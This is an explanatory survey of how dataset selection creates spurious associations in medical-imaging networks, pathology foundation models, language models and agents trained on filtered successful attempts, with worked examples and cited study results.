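DeGrave and colleagues call the problem "worst-case confounding", but we can also describe it as selection. The causal diagrams for both descriptions have arrows to the image from infection, because it changes the lungs, and from the source, because hospitals differ in their scanners, markers and how they position patients. In the selection diagram, infection and source also have arrows into S, which represents inclusion in the dataset, because developers kept infected patients from one source and uninfected patients from the other. In the confounding diagram, infection and source instead share a cause, such as the date of the X-ray.

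Both descriptions are partly right. The hospitals that supplied the positive images also treated uninfected patients, and the absence of those patients is a result of selection. But *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) reports that ChestX-ray14 ends in 2015 and PadChest in 2017. Those archives contain no COVID-19 patients because the disease did not exist yet, not because anyone removed them.

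Both descriptions lead to the same prediction. In Dataset II, an image's source perfectly identifies its label, so a network can succeed by using anything that reveals the source. A network that does this will fail where infected and uninfected patients come from the same hospital.

But they need different repairs. If selection removed the uninfected patients, developers can go back to the same hospitals and collect their X-rays. If the date separated the groups, a 2015 archive contains no infected patients, so developers have to replace the archive or compare only X-rays from the same period. The difference also matters in less extreme datasets, as it did for the two online shops with the same review counts.

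A penalty during training could not have made up for the missing images. A penalty applied within each label relies on differences between sources, but all patients in Dataset II with the same label come from the same source. Penalizing all information about the source would also remove the signs of infection, because source and label coincide. DeGrave and colleagues rule out unsupervised domain adaptation, a popular group of methods, for this reason.

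### What a diagram could have predicted

Castro, Walker and Glocker described this problem before the pandemic in *Causality matters in medical imaging* (2019). In their scheme, as with the filtered reviews, a false association can arise only when selection depends on the image and the label together. They give curated benchmark datasets as an example. Their rule also covers selection by causes of the image, such as the hospital or scanner. They separately warn about acquisition shift, a change in how scanners or imaging procedures turn the same anatomy into an image.

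They recommend that developers find out how a dataset was collected, decide whether the image causes the label or the reverse, look for differences between the training data and the intended setting, and draw the full causal diagram. For the pooled X-rays, these steps would have shown that the disease causes the image, that the sources used different equipment and processing, and that selection depended on source and label together. A developer could then have predicted a false association between source and label without training a network.

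The diagram would have been most useful for Dataset II. Its positives and negatives came from separate archives, which drawing S would have made obvious. DeGrave and colleagues initially expected this dataset to offer fewer shortcuts because it came from a single region.

Castro and colleagues' method could not have predicted that the networks would use laterality markers and shoulders, or how far the AUC would fall. The method also depends on good records of where images came from. Ben Ahmed and colleagues note that the exact origin of many widely used COVID-19 images was unknown, so a developer might not have known which arrows to draw in the causal diagram.

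### Shortcuts inside the lungs

Erasing the markers would not have solved the problem, because hospitals' images also differ in contrast and sharpness. These differences are hard to remove, since the signs of disease consist of contrast too. Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023), in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, found a way to test a dataset for them:

1. They took 46,894 X-rays of patients with no findings, split them at random into two halves, and changed the contrast of one half.
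2. They trained a network to tell the halves apart. It could learn only contrast, because no image showed disease.
3. They checked the network on X-rays from Henry Ford Health, where positives and negatives came from the same hospitals and months. Its AUC for COVID-19 was close to 0.5, as it should be if contrast is unrelated to the disease. When they added a contrast difference to these images, it separated the groups perfectly.
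4. They applied the network to other COVID-19 datasets, and repeated the procedure for sharpness.

On COVIDx, a popular public dataset, the contrast network had an AUC of 0.81 for COVID-19 and the sharpness network had 0.84, although neither had learned anything about the disease. On three datasets curated by medical professionals, both networks scored between 0.45 and 0.56. One of these datasets contained positives and negatives from the same 11 Valencian hospitals. DeGrave and colleagues had used positives from the same regional project but combined them with negatives from an older archive.

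Zhang and colleagues then trained ordinary COVID-19 classifiers on COVIDx and on the Henry Ford images.

| Training data | AUC on images from the same dataset | AUC on three other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| COVIDx | 1.00 | 0.57 to 0.61 |
| Henry Ford | 0.78 | 0.75 to 0.79 |

The classifier with the much lower score in its own test did much better in every other test. This supports collecting both groups from the same hospitals. The comparison doesn't show how much of the COVIDx failure was due to contrast and sharpness, because the two training sets also differed in other ways.

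Developers also can't safely fill the gaps with artificial images. Zhang and colleagues' contrast network distinguished real X-rays from ones made by a generative model almost perfectly. If a developer used generated X-rays to stand in for a missing group, a classifier could learn to recognize generated images instead of the disease.

Researchers still train and test networks on images from the same mixed collection. In *A Bio-Inspired Framework for Reducing Appearance Bias Dominance and Framing Sensitivity*, Batchuluun, Lee and colleagues (2026) penalize a network for focusing outside the lungs and for depending too heavily on shape, texture or brightness alone. This raised the F1-score, a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms, from 0.899 to 0.931. But the training and test images came from one such collection, so the improvement doesn't show that the network would work at a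 new hospital.

### When treatment misleads

In 2015, Caruana and colleagues described a pneumonia model that rated patients with asthma as low risk. It failed for a different reason. Suppose 1,000 people with asthma and 10,000 without it arrive at a hospital with pneumonia. On an ordinary ward, 20% of those with asthma and 10% of the others would die. The hospital sends everyone with asthma to intensive care, where only 5% of them die, and treats the others on the ward.

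The hospital's records include all 11,000 patients, so every keep rate is 1 and there is no selection bias. The model still learns that asthma halves the risk of death. This is correct as long as the hospital keeps treating these patients the same way. If it starts using the model to decide who can do without intensive care, the death rate among patients with asthma could rise from 5% to 20%. Collecting records from more patients treated under the same policy would not fix this problem.

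Treatment can also leave a visible proxy for the diagnosis. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube called a chest drain, so a drain in an X-ray often means someone has already made the diagnosis. Pedersen and colleagues cite an earlier study by Oakden-Rayner and colleagues in which a network detected collapsed lungs with an AUC of 0.940 in X-rays with drains and 0.770 in those without. The network was therefore less reliable for untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis.

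### Do medical foundation models still take shortcuts?

Most of these results come from networks trained for a single task. Developers now often start with a foundation model, a large network trained on many images, and adapt it to different tasks. Pedersen and colleagues tested MedCLIP, a model trained on chest X-rays and medical text, by fitting simple classifiers to its internal features. The AUC for detecting collapsed lungs was 0.840 on X-rays with chest drains and 0.812 on those without, a much smaller gap than in the older network.

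This is only weak evidence of progress. A program had labelled which X-rays without a collapsed lung showed a drain, and when the researchers inspected five images it had labelled as having no drain, three did have one. They also found signs that the model's later layers responded to drains. In a Spanish dataset, 219 of the 248 training X-rays with a collapsed lung came from one of two makes of scanner, so the model could have used the make as a shortcut. But the test set had only four X-rays with a collapsed lung from the other make, too few to tell whether it did.

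*RoentMod*, a method published in March 2026, adds one abnormality to a normal X-ray and measures how a model's other predictions change. In existing models, including foundation models, this often raised the predictions for other conditions. Some of these increases may be reasonable, since certain conditions occur together, but the test can reveal when a prediction for one condition depends on signs of another, which ordinary accuracy scores do not show.

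The evidence is more extensive in pathology, where models analyse microscope images of tissue. de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten models on tissue from five cancer types and five medical centres. For each image, they found the 50 others that the model represented most similarly, and calculated

robustness index = neighbours with the same cancer type / neighbours from the same centre.

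Only one model, Virchow2, scored above 1, with 1.2. A simple classifier using the features of another model, Phikon-v2, identified the centre with 99% accuracy and the cancer type with 83%. When a classifier that relied on similar images chose the wrong cancer type, the misleading images came disproportionately from the same centre as the patient's image. For Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest misleading images came from that centre, compared with the 20% expected by chance.

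Newer models still have the problem. *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology* (2026), by Kömen, de Jong and colleagues, found weaknesses in all 20 models tested. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports that scores on their revised index ranged from 0.463 to 0.877, where 1 would be full robustness. Models trained on more data tended to score higher. Standardizing stain colours and correcting features for differences between centres did not eliminate the drop in performance across centres.

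*Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) points out that a model can encode the centre without using it to diagnose disease. Many pathology models learn from unlabelled images, so they can learn to recognize a centre's stain or scanner even if it is unrelated to any disease, which makes the centre an easily available feature. If a developer then trains a classifier on cancer patients from one centre and healthy people from another, the centre also becomes predictive, as the source was in the COVID-19 datasets.

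Further training can make the hospital harder to identify. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* describes a 2026 experiment on the model UNI that reduced the AUC for identifying the hospital from 0.948 to 0.579, but the AUC for disease only from 0.982 to 0.961. In *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026) raised the average robustness index of ten models from 0.72 to 0.87, and performance on other tasks generally improved. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (November 2026) also reported improvements for every model tested, including an increase from 0.470 to 0.836 for Phikon-v2.

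Filiot and colleagues examined how Phikon-v2 grouped lymph-node images from five Dutch centres before and after additional training that did not use these images. Before the training, the groups partly matched the centres and had no relation to whether the tissue contained cancer. Afterwards, they largely matched the presence of cancer and had almost no relation to the centre.

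## What do choosing and filtering text do to language models?

The words in a text can reflect how it got into a dataset. People write or pick the labelled examples for a task. Biographers and volunteer editors decide whose lives to record. Programs discard most of the text on the web before a language model trains on the rest. If any of these choices depends on two properties of the text together, or on a word and a label together, the model may learn an association that the choice created.

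### Labelled examples that people write or pick

*Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) derives what happens when the people who build a dataset favour some combinations of word and label. It starts from an ideal task, called a competency problem, in which no single word gives any information about the label. Half of the examples that contain a given word are positive and half are negative, so a reader has to work out how the words combine.

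They model the collector's bias as rejection sampling, which means drawing many examples and keeping only those that pass a test. Whenever the collector draws an example that contains the word x and has a negative label, they reject it with probability r and draw again. They keep everything else. Suppose they draw 200 examples that contain x, 100 with each label. All 100 positive examples stay, along with 100 × (1 − r) of the negative ones, so the share of positives among the kept examples with x is

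100 / (100 + 100 × (1 − r)) = 1 / (2 − r).

The share is one half when r is 0 and rises to 1 as r rises to 1. The selection odds ratio is 1 / (1 − r). The online shop's moderators kept delivery complaints a third as often as other reviews, so r is two thirds and the odds ratio is 3, as before.

The number of examples does not appear in the formula, so collecting more data in the same way does not change the bias, but it does make small biases easier to detect. If r is 0.1, the share of positives is 52.6%. This is indistinguishable from chance among 100 examples, but among 10,000 it is more than five standard errors above one half. Larger datasets will therefore contain more words with a detectable association, even if the collectors are no more biased.

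Gardner and colleagues classify this as covariate shift. If the full text determines the label, rejecting examples by word and label is the same as rejecting them by their text alone, much as the curator did with the animal photographs.

They looked for such words in SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs with the same three labels as MNLI. If no word carried information about the label, each word would occur with each label a third of the time. Earlier researchers had mostly looked for words that point strongly to one label, such as "nobody", which signals a contradiction. The new test also accounts for how often a word occurs, and it found many more deviations, including common words that lean slightly toward one label. "For" and "to" had the strongest evidence of an association with the neutral label, and "there" had the strongest for entailment, the label for pairs in which the first sentence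 supports the second.

The researchers then asked whether a model had picked up these associations. For each label, they chose the 50 words with the strongest statistical evidence of an association and the 50 with the weakest. They gave each word by itself to ALBERT, a small language model fine-tuned on SNLI, once in place of the first sentence and once in place of the second, with the other left empty. On average, the model gave the label a higher probability for the strongly associated words:

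| Label | Difference in the model's probability |
|---|---|
| Entailment | +14.7 percentage points |
| Neutral | +7.9 points |
| Contradiction | +12.5 points |

On RTE, a similar dataset about a hundredth of the size, the difference was only 2.2 points. Gardner and colleagues attribute this to the amount of data, but they also used a different model for RTE. A larger weakness of the test, which they acknowledge, is that the model receives only one word, so the result may overstate how much that word matters in a real sentence pair. Editing one cue in a complete sentence, as Ravuru and Srivastava did, is a better test of a spurious causal belief.

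It is also debatable whether all these associations are faults. "Amazing" is more common in favourable film reviews even when nobody has rejected any reviews. If 80% of the reviews that contain it were positive, the formula would give r = 0.75, as though someone had thrown away three quarters of the negative ones. Gardner and colleagues accept that the word is useful to a developer who wants to sort real reviews, but consider it a distraction for one who wants a machine to understand how people express opinions, since "amazing" also occurs in negations and sarcasm. They also exempt some associations. In a task about whether a phrase belongs to a verb or a noun (we eat spaghetti "with forks" or "with meatballs"), they note that a phrase with "of" hardly ever belongs to the verb "have", which is a fact about English.

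Their ideal is thus a standard for testing understanding, and ordinary text doesn't meet it. A word can fail the test without there being selection bias in the epidemiologists' sense. To show such bias, a researcher would have to compare the dataset with the population it came from. SNLI is still a fairly clear case of distortion, because crowd workers wrote many of its sentences on request, and words like "cat" and "sleeping" have no general connection with whether one sentence supports another.

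The model also shows when common remedies should work. Hiring more annotators helps if their habits differ, because their biases then tend to cancel out, but not if they all follow the same instructions or share the same prejudices. Editing finished examples helps if the edits change the label about half the time. When editors revised questions in the BoolQ dataset, the label changed 43% of the time for a typical word, and almost all words in the edited questions looked neutral. When editors revised film reviews, they changed the label every time, and the words were as biased as before, because a word that editors leave in place becomes associated with the opposite label.

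Further selection can help. A subset of SNLI that another research group had selected as ambiguous for models contained far fewer biased words than a random subset of the same size, and models trained on it generalized better.

ALBERT is tiny by current standards, but larger models can also pick up a word from a filtered dataset. The restaurant reviews that Africa and Mani filtered by mentions of ambiance had this effect on much newer models, though the effect was usually partial.

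### Who gets written about

Most of what a language model reads has no labels, and people wrote it for other reasons than training a model. The selection happened earlier, when somebody decided that a person was worth writing about. In *Selection Bias Induced Spurious Correlations in Large Language Models* (2022), the independent researcher Emily McMilin proposed that this makes models associate gender with dates and places. Her causal diagram for Wikipedia looks like this:

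```
date or place ──→ access to resources ←── gender
                          │
                          ↓
                          S
```

People need education, money and connections to become known enough for a biography, and access to these depends on gender and on when and where they lived. A random person born in 1801 is about equally likely to be a man or a woman. If the person has a Wikipedia page (denoted S), "a man" is a much better guess. That guess is less safe for someone with a page who was born in 2001.

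As with the shop's two filters, date and gender can both affect inclusion without becoming associated among the selected biographies. If women had always been a tenth as likely as men to get a biography, they would make up about 9% of biographies in every period, and the date would not help predict gender. The association appears only if women's disadvantage has changed over time. It has, according to figures from earlier research collected in *Survival of the Notable* (Huq and Ciampaglia, 2024). Women account for 5% to 10% of the available biographies of people born in the 17th and 18th centuries, but about 18.5% of all biographies on English Wikipedia. If both sexes were equally common in reality, selection has made the odds that a biography is of a woman roughly two to four times as high in the whole collection as in the older group.

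Wikipedia's editors select the text further. Huq and Ciampaglia analysed the site's deletion debates from 2001 to 2023 and found that editors nominated women's biographies for deletion sooner than men's. When Donna Strickland won a Nobel Prize in physics in 2018, she had no page, although the two men who shared the prize had had pages since 2005. Editors had drafted an article about her but never published it. But Yunus, Chen and Demartini (2025), in *Exploring Wikipedia Gender Diversity Over Time*, found that the share of articles about women had risen steadily for 20 years.

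Biographies are also unevenly distributed by place. In *Augmenting the availability of historical GDP per capita estimates through machine learning* (2025), 77.9% of 237,000 biographies of people born between 1100 and 1900 were of people who had lived in Europe or North America. This imbalance links place to gender only if women's disadvantage also differs between countries.

### McMilin's tests

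McMilin tested the prediction on BERT and RoBERTa, which learn by filling in hidden words. For her second study, *Selection Collider Bias in Large Language Models* (2022), she wrote sentences that mention only a person's existence, such as "In 1953, ___ was a teenager", and recorded the probabilities of male and female pronouns in the gap. She combined two sentence patterns, five verb forms and six life stages to make 60 sentences for each date, with dates from 1801 to 2001. She did the same for 20 countries, the ten lowest and ten highest in the World Economic Forum's ranking of gender equality.

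In both models, female pronouns became more likely relative to male ones as the date got later or the country ranked higher. Each model came in a base and a large version, and McMilin saw no obvious trend with size.

She then put dates in front of more complicated sentences. In "The doctor told the man that ___ would be on vacation next week", the missing pronoun refers to the doctor, whose gender is unknown. Moving the date from the start of the 20th century to the 2010s changed the large RoBERTa model's probability of a female pronoun by 14 percentage points. In "The doctor told the man that ___ would be at risk without the vaccination", the pronoun refers to the man, and the same change of date changed the probability by 0.1 points. Because only the date changed, the 14-point difference is evidence of a spurious causal belief, although the date mattered only when the sentence didn't indicate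 the person's gender.

This differs from the shortcuts in the X-rays, where the networks largely relied on other cues even though signs of disease were available. McMilin describes the use of dates as a last resort, and illustrates this with a simulation in *Underspecification in Language Modeling Tasks* (2022). She kept about 5% of an artificial population, which made two unrelated variables correlate. The correlation strongly affected predictions when the input contained no cause of the correct answer, but hardly affected them when it did.

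### Is selection the only explanation?

The results fit McMilin's diagram, but they would also fit others. English writers long used "he" for a person of unknown gender. If old texts use "he" this way, a model could link 1801 with "he" even if the record left out no women. *Man Made Language Models?* (2025) studies the equivalent habit in French, where masculine forms are the default for mixed groups and for people whose gender is irrelevant.

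Writers also described men and women differently in different periods. *Fine-Tuned LLMs are "Time Capsules" for Tracking Societal Bias Through Books* (2025) reports on models fine-tuned on books from particular decades. When asked about a homemaker, one model named a woman in 50% of its responses after training on books from the 1950s and 34% after training on books from the 1970s. When asked about a chief executive, it named a man in 60% of responses for the 1950s, 50% for the 1960s and 62% for the 1970s, so the share fell and then rose. In these cases the date affects the wording directly, so the diagram does not need S.

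McMilin's first study roughly checked the role of selection. Women feel more welcome in some Reddit communities than in others, so she expected a model trained on text selected through Reddit to associate the communities' names with gender. RoBERTa had trained on web pages that Reddit users shared, and BERT had not. The association was between a fifth and a tenth as strong in BERT as in RoBERTa. However, the two models also differ in other ways, and McMilin doubted that the communities' names were neutral to begin with and called for more robust tests.

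A more direct approach is to change the text and train again. Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026), in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, did this with a small BERT-like model and a corpus of about 100 million words, in which male terms were twice as common as female ones. For every sentence with a gendered term, they added a copy with the gender swapped. The resulting model had a clearly weaker preference for stereotypical sentences over anti-stereotypical ones. Duplicating the same number of random sentences had only a small effect, so the gender imbalance does contribute to what the model learns. But swapping removes links between gender and everything else, whether they came from missing biographies, from grammar or from real differences in how people lived. Isolating McMilin's explanation would require adding the missing biographies and leaving the rest of the text as it is.

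### Newer models

BERT and RoBERTa date from 2018 and 2019, but McMilin extended the test to models up to GPT-4 Turbo Preview in a 2024 version of *Underspecification in Language Modeling Tasks*. The number of parameters grew more than a thousandfold between BERT and GPT-3, with relatively little effect on the association. Later training had a larger effect, especially fine-tuning on instructions and on human ratings. The association was stronger in GPT-4 Turbo Preview than in GPT-4, so it was not simply fading as models improved.

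The closest recent evidence is about occupations and housework instead of dates. In *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male*, Kazemi, Popli and colleagues (2026) surveyed 695 people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria about who usually performs 22 roles. They asked eight models, including GPT-5.1, the same question. They also asked the models, without mentioning gender, to write scripts and other media about a person in each role.

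When asked directly, the five general-purpose models gave answers that correlated closely with the survey (0.81 on average). When writing, the eight models shifted towards men by 0.72 on a scale from −2 to 2, and the shift was statistically significant for six of them. The share of male characters was close to the roughly 75% that earlier researchers counted in film and television.

We would expect this if the models had learned from stories that mostly portray men. As in McMilin's sentences, the association appears when the prompt leaves gender open, although the models can describe the real situation when asked. The shift was significant in Hindi, Swahili and Yoruba, but much smaller and not significant in English prompts about India, Kenya and Nigeria. Swahili and Yoruba have no gendered pronouns, so a habit of writing "he" for everyone probably doesn't fully explain the shift in those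 languages. But Kazemi and colleagues did not change any training data, so they could not test whether the selection of characters caused the shift.

### What filters remove from web text

Developers of large models usually start from Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages, and run programs that remove pages in the wrong language, repetitive or badly written text, and text that looks toxic. Few pages remain after this filtering. For example, a well-known set of filters called DCLM-Baseline kept 2.1% of the text in a sample of the archive (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026, *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*). When filters keep so little, the remaining text can differ greatly from the archive as a whole.

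*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) audited four toxicity filters on sentences from 102,727 web documents. Two of the filters are word lists, one of slurs (Hatebase) and one of sexual terms (from the company Shutterstock). The other two, Dolma and HateBERT, are trained classifiers. The paper also tested three guardrails, which are models that check prompts and answers when a chatbot is in use and so don't affect what it learned in pretraining.

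| System | Cisgender people | Transgender people | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock list (filter) | 48.5% | 76.8% | 47.3% | 61.4% |
| Llama Guard (guardrail) | 21.5% | 38.1% | 19.4% | 30.1% |
| MD-Judge (guardrail) | 33.0% | 48.1% | 31.3% | 43.3% |
| Qwen3Guard (guardrail) | 43.6% | 68.3% | 42.1% | 56.5% |

The table shows, for each group, the share of sentences mentioning it that each system flagged. The pattern wasn't universal, since Hatebase flagged 3.5% of the sentences about transgender people and 5.7% of those about cisgender people. The Shutterstock list flagged 99.3% of the sentences that mentioned Central Americans, while Dolma flagged 8.1% and HateBERT 0.4%.

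These percentages are high because they cover only sentences that at least one of the four filters flagged. This sample was selected by an "or" rule, like the patients in Berkson's hospital. Suppose the web has 1,000 sentences about each of two groups, and a word list flags 100 in each. A second filter independently flags 100 sentences about the first group and 20 about the second. At least one filter has then flagged 190 sentences about the first group and 118 about the second. Among these flagged sentences, the word list flagged 53% of those about the first group and 85% of those about the second, although it flagged 10% of all sentences about each group.

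The audit's figures for the filters therefore show which filter flagged a sentence, but not how much of all the text about a group the filters remove. The guardrails' figures have a similar problem, because all three guardrails tended to agree with the Shutterstock list.

Other research suggests that filters remove text unevenly. Stranisci and colleagues cite a 2021 study that found that word lists of this kind suppress harmless text by queer people and sex educators. Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation*, cite evidence that toxicity filters can disproportionately remove text in dialect.

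Much of what the filters flag may also be worth keeping. Two linguistics students read 500 sentences for the audit and would have kept 88.5% of the ones a filter flagged. But the researchers deliberately included many sentences on which the systems disagreed, so this figure isn't the filters' error rate on the web as a whole. Two students are also a small panel for a question on which people differ.

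### Does uneven removal create new associations?

Removing text about a group makes the group rarer in the training data, so a model may know less about it, but the model does not necessarily learn anything false. As with the reviews that mention delivery, removing half of the sentences about a group at random would not change the group's associations. A filter creates a new association only if it removes some kinds of sentences about the group more often than others.

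For example, a classifier might treat a group's name as a sign of toxicity. Suppose it removes 80% of the hostile sentences about each of groups A and B, but 40% of the friendly sentences about A and 5% of those about B.

| Sentences | Hostile | Friendly | Share hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, before filtering | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| Group B, before filtering | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| Group A, after filtering | 20 | 540 | 3.6% |
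| Group B, after filtering | 20 | 855 | 2.3% |

The filter makes hostility much rarer for both groups. But the odds of hostility, which were equal before filtering, are now 1.6 times as high for group A as for group B. With other keep rates, the odds could have been higher for group B instead. Stranisci and colleagues report how often each system flagged a group, but not separate rates for hostile and friendly sentences, and they did not train a model.

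Some researchers assume that selection creates associations during pretraining. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in LLMs via Causality-Aware Post-Training* (2025) draws the prompt as a common effect of the events it describes and the reasoning it calls for. It assumes that data collection links these two causes and that the model then carries the link into later tasks. The diagram is reasonable, but it is not evidence that this happens.

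Trhlik and colleagues removed all toxic or hateful sentences, 3.39% of the total, from a corpus and trained a model on the rest. This model preferred stereotypes less often than one trained on the full corpus, and was slightly worse at language. Removing the same number of harmless sentences instead harmed language ability equally but did not reduce the preference for stereotypes as much, so the toxic sentences had contributed to that preference.

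When the researchers had a large language model rewrite the toxic sentences politely, the improvement was surprisingly small. They suspect the rewriting introduced that model's biases.

In this experiment, a toxicity filter reduced unwanted associations overall. The score combines many groups and stereotypes, so these associations could still have increased for one group. The model was far smaller than those in general use, and the researchers recommend confirming any promising result on larger models.

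Quality filters may matter as much as toxicity filters. *SLAyiNG* (2025) examined queer slang in a one-billion-parameter model trained on the Dolma corpus. The model was worse at predicting slang terms in sentences that Dolma's quality filter scored low, whereas toxicity scores made no significant difference. This suggests that the quality filter had removed much of the slang, but the low-scoring sentences may also have been harder to predict for other reasons. The result doesn't show what the model associates with people who use the slang.

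### The case for filtering less

Mohri and colleagues questioned whether developers need to filter at all. They applied five filters separately to a random sample of about 670 million tokens (words or pieces of words) from Common Crawl. They then trained models with 15 million to 7 billion parameters on the results, often repeating the same text many times.

| Filter | Share of text kept |
|---|---|
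| Minimum number of common English words | 50.4% |
| No excessive repetition | 45.3% |
| English only | 28.2% |
| RefinedWeb (these and similar filters) | 13% |
| DCLM-Baseline (RefinedWeb plus quality scores and removal of duplicates) | 2.1% |

The smallest models did better on filtered text. Models with 330 million parameters or more did best on the unfiltered sample if they trained for long enough. Large models even benefited from extra documents with shuffled words. From runs on samples of up to 10 billion tokens, Mohri and colleagues estimate that, for a pool of 240 trillion tokens, unfiltered text would overtake RefinedWeb at around 10³⁰ calculations. That is about 2,000 times as many as in the largest training run they cite, so filtering still saves developers a great deal of computing.

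Their explanation resembles the distinction between covariate shift and a change in P(Y | X). They think a large model can learn to tell junk from good text and treat them differently, so a different mix of documents does little harm. False statements in otherwise normal text do more harm, because a model that often reads that the capital of France is Copenhagen will learn it. They searched documents related to exam questions and found few such statements. For astronomy questions, for example, an average of 2.03 documents per question supported the correct answer and 0.14 contradicted it.

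Mohri and colleagues measured how well the models predicted three collections of relatively clean text. They did not measure stereotypes, and none of their filters was mainly a toxicity filter, so their results don't conflict with those of Trhlik and colleagues. A developer who followed Mohri and colleagues' advice would avoid the associations that filters create, but would keep the toxic sentences that made the small model's stereotypes worse. Common Crawl would still contain only what people chose to write and publish, including all the biographies of men born in 1801.

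## What does training only on successful attempts teach about cause and effect?

Developers who train agents often collect many attempts at a task, keep the ones that succeeded, and train a model to imitate them. Success depends on both what the agent did and luck, so keeping only the successes is selection on a collider.

```
action ──→ return ←── luck
             │
             ↓
             S
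```

The return is the total reward that an attempt earns.

### A gamble that never seems to lose

Suppose an agent can choose a safe action, which always gives a reward of 1, or a gamble, which gives a reward of 5 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing. The gamble's average reward is 0.5, half that of the safe action. The data contain 1,000 attempts at each.

| Attempts kept | Safe actions | Gambles | Share safe | Average payoff from copying the kept actions |
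|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% | 0.75 |
| Return above 0 | 1,000 | 100 | 91% | 0.95 |
| Return of at least 5 | 0 | 100 | 0% | 0.50 |

The lower cut-off removes 900 losing gambles and leaves mostly safe actions. The higher cut-off removes every safe action, so a model trained on the remaining attempts will always gamble. The cut-off therefore determines whether a model that copies actions learns something false about which action is better.

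With either cut-off, a model that predicts payoffs would wrongly learn that gambling always pays 5, because the developer threw away every gamble that didn't. Choosing to gamble had no connection with being lucky until the filtering left only lucky gamblers in the data.

### Asking for a high return

Some methods train on all the attempts but have the same problem. A Decision Transformer learns to predict an agent's next action from the situation and the return the attempt went on to earn. A developer then asks for a high return, and the model produces the actions that usually preceded one. If the developer asks for a return of 5 in the example above, the model will gamble.

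Asking for 1 would work there, because only the safe action pays exactly 1. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, built a gambling environment where this doesn't work either. It has three actions, each of which makes up a third of the data. One always pays 1. Another pays 1 half the time but loses so much otherwise that it averages −2.5. The third is also a losing gamble. Among the attempts that earned 1, two thirds took the safe action and one third took the second action. A model that copies these proportions earns

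2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−2.5) = −0.17

on average, although it could earn 1 every time. More data would only let the model estimate the two proportions more precisely.

Paster and colleagues prove when asking for an outcome reliably produces it. The condition is that, given everything that has happened so far, knowing that the attempt will reach the outcome says nothing more about how the environment will respond:

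P(next state | history, outcome reached) = P(next state | history).

A return of 1 fails this condition in the gambling environment, because knowing that a gamble earned 1 reveals that it won.

Their remedy, ESPER, replaces each attempt's return with an average over similar attempts. A neural network first sorts the attempts into clusters. Its training rewards clusters that help predict the agent's actions and penalizes clusters that help predict the environment's responses, so winning and losing gambles should end up together. ESPER then labels each attempt with its cluster's average return and trains a policy, the rule by which an agent chooses actions, on these labels. In the example with 1,000 gambles, every gamble would get the label 0.5 and every safe action would get 1. Asking the policy for the highest label would then give the safe action.

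The experiments tested this in the gambling environment and two games. In Connect Four, the opponent played perfectly except that it sometimes failed to block the rightmost column. Half of the recorded games came from a player that put every piece in that column, which won only if the opponent failed to block it. The second game was a short version of the puzzle 2048, in which new tiles appeared at random. The table also includes conservative Q-learning, which estimates the average future return of each action. The best possible score in each task is 1.

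| Task | Decision Transformer | ESPER | Conservative Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.61 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.70 |

The paper's text gives the Decision Transformer's result in Connect Four as 0.2, but the paper is inconsistent about this figure. In 2048, training the Decision Transformer on all 5 million frames instead of 5% of them did not help. The researchers chose these tasks for their randomness, which favours ESPER. On simulated walking and running tasks, where luck plays little part, ESPER and the Decision Transformer performed about equally well. ESPER also needs a reasonably good model of the environment, which may be hard to learn when the environment is complicated.

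### When is a high return good evidence?

Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, give three conditions under which asking for a return is sound:

- **Coverage:** at least a share α of the attempts earned the target return.
- **Near-determinism:** each action has a usual result in each situation, and the probability of anything else is at most ε.
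- **Consistency:** the target falls by the amount of each reward as the agent collects it.

If an attempt has H steps and each reward lies between 0 and 1, the policy's average return then falls short of the target by at most

ε × (1/α + 2) × H².

With no randomness, ε is zero and so is the shortfall. A little randomness can still cause a large shortfall. If we divide the payoffs in the first example by 5 to fit the scale, asking for the top payoff gives ε = 0.1, α = 0.05 and a bound of 2.2. That bound guarantees nothing, since the payoff can't exceed 1. If the gamble paid only once in a million tries, the environment would be almost deterministic, but the bound would still be about 2, because attempts that reached the target would be rarer too.

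Brandfonbrener and colleagues obtained similar guarantees for keeping only the best fraction of attempts, so the conditions also apply to ordinary filtering. Coverage can be a problem even when outcomes don't depend on luck. In one of their deterministic examples, the number of attempts needed to find a good policy grows exponentially with the number of steps, because the data hardly ever contain an attempt that goes well from start to finish.

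### Attempts that pass or fail

Developers of language-model agents often use a simpler criterion. They run an agent many times on programming tasks, keep the attempts whose code passes a set of tests, and fine-tune a model on them. This is called rejection-sampling fine-tuning. For a single task with a pass-or-fail result, Bayes' rule gives the share of each action in the kept data:

share among kept attempts = share among all attempts × (pass rate with this action / overall pass rate).

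Suppose an agent uses a good approach on 10% of its attempts and passes 90% of those. It uses a poor approach on the rest and passes 10% of those. Its overall pass rate is 18%. Each approach provides half of the passing attempts, so a model trained to copy those attempts will use the good approach half the time and pass 50% of its own. A second round of collecting and filtering would raise the pass rate to 82%, and a third to 89%.

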